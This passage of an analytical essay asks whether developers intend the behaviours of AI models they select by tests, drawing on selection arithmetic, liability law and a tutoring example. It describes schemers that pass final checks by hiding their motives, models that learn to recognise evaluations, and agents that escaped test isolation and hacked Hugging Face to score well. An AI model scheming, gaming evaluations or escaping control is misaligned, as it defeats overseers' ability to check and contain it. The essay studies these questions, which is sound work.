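Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, because the failure is evidence that the whole list is bad. After five failures and a pass, it is about 1 in 59,000. Developers who keep trying ideas until a model passes will end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as if they had never tested. Rejecting models can only help if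 some candidates are aligned and others are not, and a long run of failures is a reason to doubt that.

The second objection is that developers learn from what failed rather than picking their next idea at random, which brings rejection closer to training. A team might add the test to the penalty, tune its recipes to raise the test score, or use a failure only as a reason to investigate what went wrong. Each puts less pressure on the model to get round the test than the one before. MacDermott accepts that real developers search more cleverly than his example assumes, but replies that choosing between finished models by their results on held-back data causes far less trouble in practice than training on that data.

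Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) warn in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that developers who keep finding bad motives may end up training on something closely correlated with their own tests. The model could then learn to behave well in evaluations, or to recognise when it is in one. They think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A published reply to MacDermott accepts his formula but disputes the conclusion he draws from it. The final odds that a model is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by a measure of how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. Training on the test can raise the first number while lowering the second. Suppose it makes the test useless, so that every model passes, but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The developers then have a 60% chance of an aligned model on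 their first attempt, compared with 50% after five or six attempts if they keep the test for the end. If training on the test raised the share only to 20%, keeping it for the end would be better.

The reply suggests that a test is most worth training on when a model is still too weak to fake a good result. Training on a simple question about the model's aims might shape a weak model's character before it becomes hard to change, though a stronger model could answer dishonestly. A company whose training runs each cost billions of dollars may also be able to discard only a few. The reply also suggests that developers with a good test and several attempts should use the failures to identify and drop bad training ideas, instead of choosing again from the same list.

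*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes using some tests for training and others for evaluation. This works only if the evaluation tests catch faults that the training tests miss. If both miss the same faults, passing the evaluation tests adds little evidence beyond passing the training tests.

These arguments are relevant to intention because whether a selector intends a behaviour depends partly on what the selector believes about the model. A team can learn something about its model from a pass on a test it kept out of training, but it may learn almost nothing from a pass on a test it used in training.

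### Counting bits

A yes-or-no verdict distinguishes between two possibilities, so it carries at most one bit of information. A series of $k$ verdicts distinguishes between at most $2^k$ possibilities and so carries at most $k$ bits. Verdicts carry less information when they are predictable. In MacDermott's example, where 82% of candidates fail, each verdict carries 0.68 bits on average.

The tutoring company keeps one of eight candidates, a choice that carries at most three bits of information. A model with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to store. Many of those bits have little effect on what the model does, but three bits are too few even to specify whether the tutor should respond to each of four kinds of mistake with praise or correction.

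The kept model can have a behaviour only if at least one candidate had it, so choosing among $n$ candidates multiplies the probability of any behaviour by at most $n$. If one tutor in a thousand would praise only wrong answers about fractions, a company that picks from eight has at most a 0.8% chance of getting such a tutor, even if it is trying to get one.

Researchers usually measure the effect of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities after selection, $q$, with those before it, $p$:

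$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

For each possible outcome $y$, the fraction is how many times more likely selection has made that outcome. The divergence is the average of the fraction's logarithm over the outcomes that selection produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

A much-used formula gives this divergence when a selector draws $n$ samples and keeps the one with the highest score. Most of the research concerns single answers from a language model, but the mathematics is the same for whole models drawn independently from the base distribution. Give each possible model a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the proportion of the base distribution that scores no higher. A model drawn at random is equally likely to have any rank. The best of $n$ has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so selection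 makes models of rank $u$ more likely by a factor of $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, or about 2.65 bits. It grows slowly with $n$, so a selector who tests 1,000 candidates and keeps the best moves the distribution by only about 8.5 bits.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad. The best of $n$ samples is good with probability $1 - 1/2^n$, so with 16 samples a good result is almost certain. Selection can at most double the probability of a good outcome, so the divergence cannot exceed one bit, however many samples the selector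 draws. The formula gives 2.65 bits for 16 samples and grows without limit as $n$ increases.

The derivation above fails in this case because half of the base distribution has the same rank. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is nearly exact when every outcome is so unlikely that the $n$ samples rarely include the same one twice. For instance, if no outcome has a probability above one in a million, the error for 16 samples is less than 0.0005 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives the formula as a bound, along with similar bounds for other measures of divergence.

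### What the bits are spent on

If a fraction $p$ of candidates pass a test and the rest are rejected, selection makes each passing model $1/p$ times as likely as before, which is a shift of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. MacDermott's test has an 18% pass rate, so the shift is 2.47 bits.

Only part of that shift concerns alignment. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematical problems, gives the smallest shift that can raise the frequency of success from $\alpha$ to $\eta$:

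$$\eta \ln \frac{\eta}{\alpha} + (1-\eta) \ln \frac{1-\eta}{1-\alpha}$$

Raising the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% takes at least 0.74 bits. The remaining 1.74 bits come from separating models that pass from models of the same kind that fail, and nearly all of that is from picking out the one in ten misaligned models that can pass. So the developers' test has done more to find misaligned models that look good than to find aligned models, even though the developers wanted only aligned ones.

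Selection cannot produce success if no candidate could ever succeed. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a form of reinforcement learning that penalises KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting model has no chance of producing a successful answer, no shift of finite KL divergence can produce one. The reward also has no effect if every answer the model could give is already successful. In both cases the best policy is the starting model itself.

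The same holds for any behaviour unrelated to the test. Selection makes passing models more likely relative to failing ones, but it doesn't change the proportions among the models that pass. If 30% of the tutors that training would produce use football examples, and this doesn't affect the ratings, then the kept tutor has a 30% chance of using them, which comes entirely from the base distribution. A behaviour correlated with passing can become more common without causing the pass, which is selection of a property without selection for it.

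### The same behaviour from different motives

A behavioural test can't distinguish two models that behave identically in it, even if different internal processes produce the behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris build their "behavioral selection model" around this problem. They describe an AI as a combination of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training or developers to select it. Some patterns are motives, which favour actions expected to lead to a particular result. Calling them motives is a way to predict behaviour and doesn't imply that anything in the network resembles a human wish.

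Their main example is a coding agent that gets a reward for passing test cases and for a good score from another model. Three kinds of motive could earn the highest reward:

- A fitness-seeker aims at the reward itself, or at something closely tied to being selected, such as having influence once the developer releases it.
- A schemer has some further long-term goal and behaves well because release would help it reach that goal.
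- A kludge is a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing test cases and flattering the grader, that happen to add up to a high reward in training.

An agent with the motive the developers intended may do worse than agents with any of the other three. If a test case is wrong, an agent that writes honest code will fail it, while the other three will find a way to pass. The more mistakes the reward contains, the stronger the selection against the intended motive.

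The intended motive could still win. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to updating a probability, where the starting point matters as well as the evidence. Much of current models' behaviour still comes from pretraining, and many models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain forms of cheating because they never tried them. Schemers could have a great many long-term goals, which makes training more likely to produce one of them, but reasoning about a long-term goal takes time, and training may favour motives that work faster.

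Accepting or rejecting finished models adds a second round of selection, which can correct the results of training. For example, developers might credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks only reward will take the offer, and the developers can reject it. A competent schemer will refuse because it is trying to get released. The final check may therefore remove some models with bad motives while favouring those that hide their motives best.

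*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen's follow-up, explains that the difference matters even if all these models behave alike in training, because they may behave very differently afterwards. A model that wants long-term power could disable the systems that monitor it once it has the chance, while a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently. Mallen also says that the original account left out how an AI's reflection might change its motives, and that this reflection could be the main influence on them.

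Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much gloomier conclusion from the same ambiguity. In the online resources for their book, they explain why an AI might pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it to pursue. They imagine that an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, any of which would get the barn painted. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they explain why they expect selection to produce a substitute for the real goal. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, but a squirrel needn't know anything about winter to hide them. An instinct for hoarding was much easier to evolve than a brain that could plan for the spring.

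A liking for sugar led our ancestors to nutritious food, but it now leads people to junk food because their surroundings have changed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI models' flattery arose in a similar way. Training rewarded answers that users approved of, and the models seem to have acquired an urge to flatter instead of a concern for what is good for the user. They conclude that people who develop AI this way play the role of natural selection, not that of an engineer.

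The argument gives good reason to think that tests of behaviour do not determine a model's motives, but weaker support for the prediction that a superintelligent AI would not steer towards anything good. That prediction depends on which motives training is likely to produce among those consistent with the tested behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris allow that the intended motives may have an advantage, since developers can describe them to the model and human writing is full of examples. The comparison with natural selection also omits that developers have aims, can read what a model writes, and can change a test they no longer trust.

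The tutor is a small example of the problem. It might praise wrong answers because training has given it a general tendency to please, a tendency to keep pupils practising, or a fixed habit of opening each reply with praise. All three could produce the same replies over a fortnight of school mathematics, but they would lead to different replies if a pupil asked the tutor to be blunt, or asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of medicine. Even the SOUGHT team, which intended the praise and kept the model for it, need not have intended any of the three, since it may never have thought about what produced the praise.

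### Selecting for many generations

A small bias in a test can have a larger effect if each generation of models descends from the last. Eicher (2026) simulated this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its true value to the world and another, its alignment signal, for how good it looks to an evaluator. A belief counts as deceptive if its value is negative and its signal is positive, although nothing in the simulation tries to deceive anyone.

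In each generation, every model takes a test whose questions activate some of its beliefs. Its score is an average of those beliefs' alignment signals, and models with higher scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation. Eicher ran each setting 50 times and added complications over five levels.

At the simplest level, the share of surviving beliefs that were deceptive depended mostly on the correlation between value and signal. With no correlation, an average of 34.7% were deceptive, compared with an expected 25% at the start. With perfect correlation, none were. Test scores were around 0.4 in both cases, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have told the two apart. Stricter selection mainly changed how fast the population settled.

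Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% of the final population. Some of that difference may come from the simulation also counting beliefs from other clusters as deceptive if they have a negative value and a positive signal. But deceptive beliefs should still have become more common, because they looked as good to the evaluator as benign ones did, and both displaced the neutral beliefs.

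Mutation, which randomly replaces some of a copied model's beliefs, gave selection more variation to act on. Under strict selection, it raised the average test score from 0.698 to 0.962. The true value of these mutating populations was slightly lower under strict selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

On its own, updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the models' true value. Gradually improving the evaluator's ability to tell good beliefs from bad reduced deception but lowered test scores, which Eicher considers economically costly. Only combining updated tests, a gradually improving evaluator and mutation reduced deception and raised true value while keeping scores about the same.

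The simulation represents dispositions as fixed numbers, but those of real models are complicated and connected, so its percentages do not predict what will happen at any company. It does show that harmful traits can become widespread in a population even when evaluators are looking for good traits and never choose a harmful one as such. Darwin's breeders changed their flocks in the same way, without planning the result.

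### From few bits to no intention

Someone could use the arithmetic to defend the tutoring company by arguing that it can't have intended its tutor's behaviour. The company supplied at most three bits, and describing everything the tutor does would take vastly more, so nearly all of the behaviour must have come from somewhere else.

Accept-or-reject decisions supply little of the detail in a model's behaviour, but it does not follow that the detail is unintended. Suppose a client spends a month reading an architect's plans for a house, down to the door handles, finds that they are exactly what she wants, and says yes. Her answer carries only one bit of information, but she may still intend every detail, including details she would never have thought of herself. If she had approved the plans without reading them, her answer would have carried the same bit, and she would have intended very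 little beyond having a house.

Supplying more information would not guarantee that the resulting behaviour was intended either. A programmer who types 10,000 lines of code specifies every character but may still write a bug without intending it.

The four tutoring teams choose the same model from the same eight candidates, so they supply the same number of bits, yet SOUGHT and USED intend the praise while TOLERATED and UNNOTICED do not. Counting bits measures how far a team's decision narrowed down the possible models. Whether the team intended a behaviour depends on the information it received from the model and what it did with that information. A team that reads thousands of lessons before accepting a model can know far more about what it is accepting than a team that sees only an average rating.

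TOLERATED shows that knowing about a behaviour is not enough to make it intended, because the behaviour must also be among the team's reasons. But a client and a selector who lack that knowledge are in very different positions. The client can look up the door handles in the plans, while nobody can yet read a model's weights that way, so the selector knows mainly what the tests and conversations happened to reveal. If a behaviour never came up in any of them, the company's defence is usually sound, but because the team did not know about the behaviour, not because its verdict was short.

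Bit counts are more useful to an outsider trying to infer a company's aims from its accept-or-reject decisions. A choice of one model from eight has only eight possible outcomes, so the choice alone can't distinguish among more than eight theories of what the company wanted. Anyone who claims that the company wanted something more specific, such as a model that praises wrong answers only when the pupil is about to give up, will also need its notes and messages.

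## The argument that every learned behaviour traces back to a human intention

Even if a few verdicts cannot make a model's behaviour intended, the other human choices behind the model might. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that every output of a machine-learning system descends from layers of human intention, so courts can always trace it to people who should answer for it. Hilbert, who studies communication and computing at the University of California, Davis, discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. His conclusion is about liability, but a reader could easily take the argument to show that companies intend whatever their models do. On that reading, all four tutoring teams intended the praise.

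### Five layers of human choice

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine-learning system cannot start learning until a person has chosen its objective, the quantity that training will try to raise or lower.
2. People also choose the training data, where to release the system, what to ask it and how to respond when it causes harm.
3. So every output descends from an unbroken chain of intentional human acts.
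4. Responsibility follows intention. The more specific a person's intention was about an output, and the more foreseeable the output, the more that person answers for it.
5. So people are responsible for what these systems do, in shares that courts can work out.

Hilbert defends the first premise by going through the main kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, people label the examples and set the penalty for mistakes. In reinforcement learning, they set the reward. Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of text, a target that people chose. Even in "unsupervised" learning, where nobody labels the data, a researcher chooses what the program should optimise. Hilbert compares such a program to an employee who is still following orders even though the manager sets only objectives.

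Sometimes one model generates the reward for another. Hilbert thinks this lengthens the chain back to a human intention without breaking it, because somebody gave the supervising model its task. The chain would break only if a system could replace its own objective with goals that didn't come from any human input, and he holds that no existing system can.

He numbers his layers from 0 to 4. The last column here applies them to the tutoring company.

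| Layer | Who acts | What they decide | In the tutoring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors, developers | What the system optimises | Treating pupils' ratings as success |
| 1. Training | Developers | Data, architecture, feedback | The eight training recipes |
| 2. Deployment | Providers | Audience, instructions, safeguards | Offering the tutor to schoolchildren |
| 3. Use | Users | Prompts | The pupils' questions and answers |
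| 4. Care after release | Users, operators | Whether to accept or correct what happens | Watching lessons and fixing faults |

There is no separate layer for choosing between finished candidates, but this step fits between training and deployment. The chain is complete in all four variants of the tutoring example, including UNNOTICED.

### A die whose maker chose the odds

Hilbert uses dice to explain how intentions can be more or less specific. Someone who makes a die with only one side knows which face will land up, and so intends that result. Someone who makes a fair six-sided die intends the odds but not the result of any particular throw. If a throw does damage, the maker's responsibility depends on how foreseeable the damage was.

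Suppose rolling the same number on a die five times in a row causes damage. Hilbert puts the chance at about 0.01% and suggests that a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the maker to the person who rolls. But 0.01% is the chance of rolling one particular number five times, such as five sixes. The chance for any number is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. If 10,000 customers each roll five times, the chance that at least one of them causes the damage is 99.96%, so the maker can foresee that somebody will almost certainly be harmed, but not who.

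On this comparison, a language model is a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer chose the process that set the odds, but not the words that any user sees. Hilbert concludes that, because the output is random, the developer is responsible for the design of the odds rather than for the particular output.

The comparison overstates how much developers know. A die's maker can calculate its odds before making it, whereas a developer has to train a model and then estimate the odds by testing it. Accept-or-reject selection is more like making eight uneven dice, rolling each one many times and keeping the one that gives the most sixes. The maker knows roughly how often that die gives a six, but may have no idea how often it gives a two.

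Testing can also miss rare results. If a tutor has a 1% chance of praising each mistake, independently of the others, there is about a 5% chance that it praises none of the first 300 mistakes its testers make. A team that chose the tutor after such a test never knew the odds of this fault, so saying that it "chose the odds" is too generous.

### Intentional acts with unintended results

The first three premises are largely right about current systems. But an intentional act can have results that nobody intended, and so can a series of intentional acts. The owners of the two flocks of Leicester sheep chose every ram and ewe deliberately, but neither intended the flocks to become different from each other.

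Hilbert's comparison with bringing up children illustrates the problem. He likens the objective to parents' basic choices about language and values, training to schooling and discipline, and deployment to the rules of a school or club. If a teenager drives badly and crashes, the bad driving traces back to many such choices. We may hold the parents responsible for handing over the car keys, but we do not conclude that they intended the crash, and Hilbert agrees that they may not have intended it.

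He distinguishes a goal, which an objective function encodes, from an intention, which is the human act of choosing that function and endorsing it. He infers that somebody's intention sets and sustains every goal in the system. But a function can encode something its designer does not know about. OpenAI deliberately built a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, and the same reward also favoured mentions of goblins. OpenAI intentionally rewarded nerdiness but did not intentionally reward goblins, just as a man who saws a plank without knowing it is Smith's does not intentionally saw Smith's plank.

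Hilbert gives an example with more serious consequences, an algorithm that allocated extra medical care in the United States. Its designers used patients' past healthcare costs as a proxy for their health needs, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. Hilbert attributes the bias to this choice of measure, not to malice. The designers intended to predict costs, and probably also to direct care to people who needed it. Neither intention includes treating Black patients worse, although their choice caused this and they could have checked for it.

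Hilbert also cites Anscombe, who held that you cannot deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end". That principle applies to the USED team, which kept the praise as a means to high ratings, but not to the TOLERATED team, which thought the praise useless, or to the UNNOTICED team.

The argument also does not easily extend to means that a model finds for itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with limited human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hilbert describes an operator that had disabled safety controls and asked the agents only to score well, and agents that found that hacking another company was the fastest way to do it. The break-in was the agents' means to a good score, and it would have been OpenAI's only if people there had planned on it. A manager who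 tells a driver to hurry to the airport does not intend the driver to run a red light, though the manager may well have to pay for any accident that results.

Taken as a claim about intention, the argument would also prove too much, because every learned behaviour descends from the same five layers and so none could be unintended. Hilbert does not claim that this descent is enough to make an output intended. He writes that the question is not whether anyone intended the harmful output, because "rarely does anyone".

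### What foreseeability contributes

Hilbert's test for liability is whether intentional decisions made a category of output a foreseeable risk of the system. The test mentions intention, but foreseeability decides most cases. If an AI tutor harms a pupil in a way that no test could have revealed and no expert could have predicted, all five layers of intention are still present, yet the developer's blame is at its weakest on Hilbert's grading. A landlord who forgets to repair a broken stair has made no deliberate decision about it, but a tenant who falls can still claim negligence because the fall was foreseeable.

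Intention still helps identify whose conduct is in question. Hilbert breaks the legal inquiry into three steps: attributing conduct to a party, asking whether it caused the harm, and dividing responsibility among everyone involved. Knowing who chose the objective or removed a safeguard helps with the first step, but it does not show that the person wanted what followed.

He grades culpability by the four levels in the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law. From most to least culpable, they are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. In SOUGHT and USED, the team acted with purpose, since it wanted the praise either for its own sake or for the ratings. In TOLERATED, it acted with knowledge. In UNNOTICED, it was negligent if a careful company would have read some of the lessons, and a team that suspected the problem and skipped the test was reckless. Saying that "it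 all descends from human intention" would obscure these distinctions.

It is still hard to decide what counts as a category. Any developer can foresee that its tutor will sometimes be wrong, but almost no developer could foresee that it will praise two fifths as the sum of a half and a third. Hilbert wants courts to assess developers' decisions at the appropriate level of generality, but the two sides in a lawsuit will disagree about which level that is. For the tutoring company, "praise that misleads pupils" seems about right. It is narrow enough to test for, and a company that selects models by users' approval has good reason to expect it after the public trouble with GPT-4o.

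Hilbert also argues that companies can control such categories. On one child safety benchmark, OpenAI's scores for resisting emotional grooming and manipulation rose from 8% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2, then fell to 77% for GPT-5.4. He regards these differences as commercial choices. The scores suggest that a safer alternative was available, which matters a great deal for negligence. But they cannot show whether anyone at OpenAI wanted the fall to 77%, accepted it for the sake of something else, or noticed it before release.

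### Looking for intent in the design

Starace and colleagues propose safeguards for deception research that ignore researchers' motives, but they still need a definition of intent to decide which algorithms are deceptive. They adapt the test from Ward and colleagues and apply it "at the design level". On their view, an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture.

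This is much narrower than tracing a behaviour to some human choice. In their own research, they built a game character that deceives in two stages. The first stage takes a profile of what the player wants and inverts it. The second uses the false profile to write advice that looks helpful but steers the player away from their real goal. The first stage has no other obvious purpose, so the design is good evidence that its builders intended the deception.

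Starace and colleagues contrast this with tests in which five leading models misled people strategically, for example by disabling oversight or adding subtle errors to their work. Nobody had designed or trained those models to deceive. The deception results from human choices about training, as Hilbert would point out, but no part of the architecture is there to produce it.

Design-level intent works less well when developers select a behaviour instead of building it. The eight tutors have the same weights in all four variants of the example, so examining the kept model's design cannot show that the SOUGHT team chose it for its praise. An investigator would have to look at how the team set up the selection. A scoring sheet that awards points for praising mistakes would be evidence that the team wanted that behaviour, but a sheet that records only pupils' ratings could have come from any of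 the four teams.

The phrase "the reason for its architecture" could also mean two things. If it means the designers' reason, the test is a version of those already applied to the teams. If it means whatever effect explains why the design survived, the praise in UNNOTICED passes the test whenever it raised the ratings, but passing is then evidence of a selected function rather than an intention. The first reading is better for judging people.

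Starace and colleagues hold that ignorance of an algorithm's deceptive function is no excuse, and that failing to understand a system adds to its developers' accountability. This is a reasonable standard for responsibility, and it would be unnecessary if the developers had intended the deception.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Hilbert's. He argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the things that learning machines do. He reasons that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual makes this control possible. The manufacturer specifies in it what the machine will do, and the operator takes responsibility for using the machine that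 way. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

Learning machines upset this arrangement because they change in use. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible value, but could not have predicted this wait. In another example, a robot pet learns to gallop because it saves battery power, then runs into a child.

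Matthias also discusses a method close to accept-or-reject selection. To solve a maze, a genetic algorithm starts with random sequences of left and right turns, removes the ones that get stuck or keep hitting walls, and recombines the rest until one gets through. In a further variant, the algorithm evolves programs, so machine-generated code comes between programmers and their product. He says the programmer's role changes from "coder" to "creator of software organisms". He thinks society has to face the responsibility gap because it will not give up such machines.

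One reply is that manufacturers know the odds even if they cannot predict each event. Matthias anticipates this and argues that such knowledge does not help to settle who is responsible, because errors can still occur even if 97% of elevators are known to run within 1% of their best performance. Hilbert's die comparison assumes the opposite, that a person can be held responsible for choosing a risky set of odds.

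Hilbert is more persuasive. Even without foreseeing that this executive would wait on this floor, the manufacturer could easily have foreseen that an elevator trained only to reduce the average wait might sometimes strand somebody, and could have set a maximum wait. Matthias nearly concedes this when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers. Once people can be held responsible for releasing a risky system, the responsibility gap covers only harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. For those, Matthias notes that societies already treat some accidents as nobody's fault and share the cost through taxes and insurance.

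The gap is even smaller for a selector. Matthias's elevator changes after it leaves the factory, whereas the tutoring company can test the finished model in as many lessons as it likes before accepting the model. Although the company cannot read the weights, it can read what the tutor writes in those lessons.

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) disputes the reasoning behind the gap, arguing that calling AI "autonomous" and "unpredictable" can mislead people who are judging whether existing liability law is adequate. She says that AI does harm through applications, and that the main difficulty is that the human conduct behind the harm is spread among many people. That seems right for a product that passes through a data supplier, a model developer and an app company. The problem is then how to divide responsibility among them, rather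 than how to find a missing culprit. But sharing responsibility for the harm does not mean that any of them intended to cause it.

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that legal tests of intent and causation fail when people cannot see how a model works. In ordinary software, a line of code that prints "Well done" after a wrong answer is evidence that a programmer put it there, and a comment may explain why. Nothing in a network's weights offers the same evidence, so a plaintiff cannot infer a purpose from the product.

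But opaque weights make the tutoring team's purpose no harder to examine, because that purpose is in the members' minds and perhaps in their messages. Opacity mainly makes it more believable that the team didn't know about the praise. The tests of intent then give the answer that the team didn't intend it. If that leaves injured people without compensation, the remedy is to stop making compensation depend on intent.

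### Paying for harm without intending it

Much of the law already allows liability for harm that nobody intended. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a ten-count suit from June 2026 that includes claims of negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. Fraud generally requires that the company knew its statements were false or did not care whether they were true. Negligence requires only carelessness, and strict liability requires neither. Florida can therefore fail to prove fraud and still win on the other claims.

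The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective products. Prighter's *Recital 31*, which reproduces a recital of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, describes manufacturers as liable "irrespective of fault" under the new product liability rules. Those rules, set out in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), count software as a product and anyone who develops a product as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

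Article 7 covers machines like Matthias's elevator by requiring courts, when deciding whether a product is defective, to consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release. Article 11 removes that defence when the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. But for Matthias, a manufacturer that cannot predict a machine's behaviour has lost control of it, even if it can update it.

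Suppose a pupil asks the tutor whether it is safe to skip a dose of medicine and suggests that it probably is. The tutor calls this excellent reasoning, and the pupil skips the dose and falls seriously ill. If a court finds that the tutor was defective and that the defect caused the illness, all four teams' companies are liable on the same terms, whatever each team thought about praise. The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to certain property and data, so a pupil who learned to add fractions wrongly would get nothing, and neither would the executive who missed a meeting.

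The pupil would have to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, and opacity might defeat the claim at this stage. Article 9 lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. Under Article 10, if technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise. Hilbert recommends a similar shift in the burden of proof for AI cases in the United States.

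Knowledge still matters in one defence: a company is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau, in *Development risks defence in the digital age*, calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law, though the directive lets member states restrict or exclude it under certain conditions. The UNNOTICED team could not use it, because the standard is what anyone could have discovered, and an hour of reading lessons would have revealed the praise.

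The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", the date given in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Since the older directive covers only products released before 9 December, neither directive covered products released on that day until a correction in May 2026 changed the date.

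### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped their testing environment.

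Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The state says that OpenAI also admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state still has to prove its allegations that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and that its statements about safety were misleading.

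In the introduction to its complaint, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" once OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It does not allege there that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack, although its opening phrase, "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", might suggest that the company meant to do it. The deliberate act it describes is testing without protections, which it links to the attack through foreseeability, much as Hilbert does.

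Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected anything like a responsibility gap, saying at a press conference that he did not accept that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

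OpenAI could lose even if it is right that the agents departed from its goals. California is relying on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, and penalize each defendant $2,500 for every violation of the competition law that the state proves.

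## Keeping a behaviour after it has been noticed

A company may not intend a behaviour when it releases a model, then find out about the behaviour and go on offering the model. Suppose that six months after release, a teacher sends the UNNOTICED team twenty transcripts in which the tutor praises wrong answers. The team reads them, discusses them at a meeting and leaves the tutor as it is. Someone could argue that the team now intends the praise:

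1. Training a model and offering it to the public are separate decisions, and a company can make the second one afresh at any time.
2. At the meeting, the team decided to keep offering the tutor, knowing that it praises wrong answers.
3. Anyone who keeps something while knowing what it does intends it to do that.
4. So the team now intends the praise, even if nobody intended it when it first appeared.

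The first two steps are enough to reject the common excuse "It came out of training that way", which explains how the tutor got the habit but not why it still has it. The third step fails because people often keep things despite what those things do. If the team left the tutor alone because a repair would take months and the ratings were good, the habit has moved from UNNOTICED to TOLERATED. If the team kept the tutor because it liked the praise or thought the ratings depended on it, the habit has moved to SOUGHT or USED.

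Only the last two changes count as adoption, which means keeping a behaviour after learning of it, at least partly because of the behaviour itself. This applies the "because of" test from *Feeney* to a later decision.

Adopting a behaviour does not make its earlier occurrences intended. Someone who trips into a swimming pool and stays in because the water is pleasant is swimming intentionally, but still fell in by accident. If the team adopts the praise in the sixth month, it intends the praise only in later lessons.

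### Evidence of adoption

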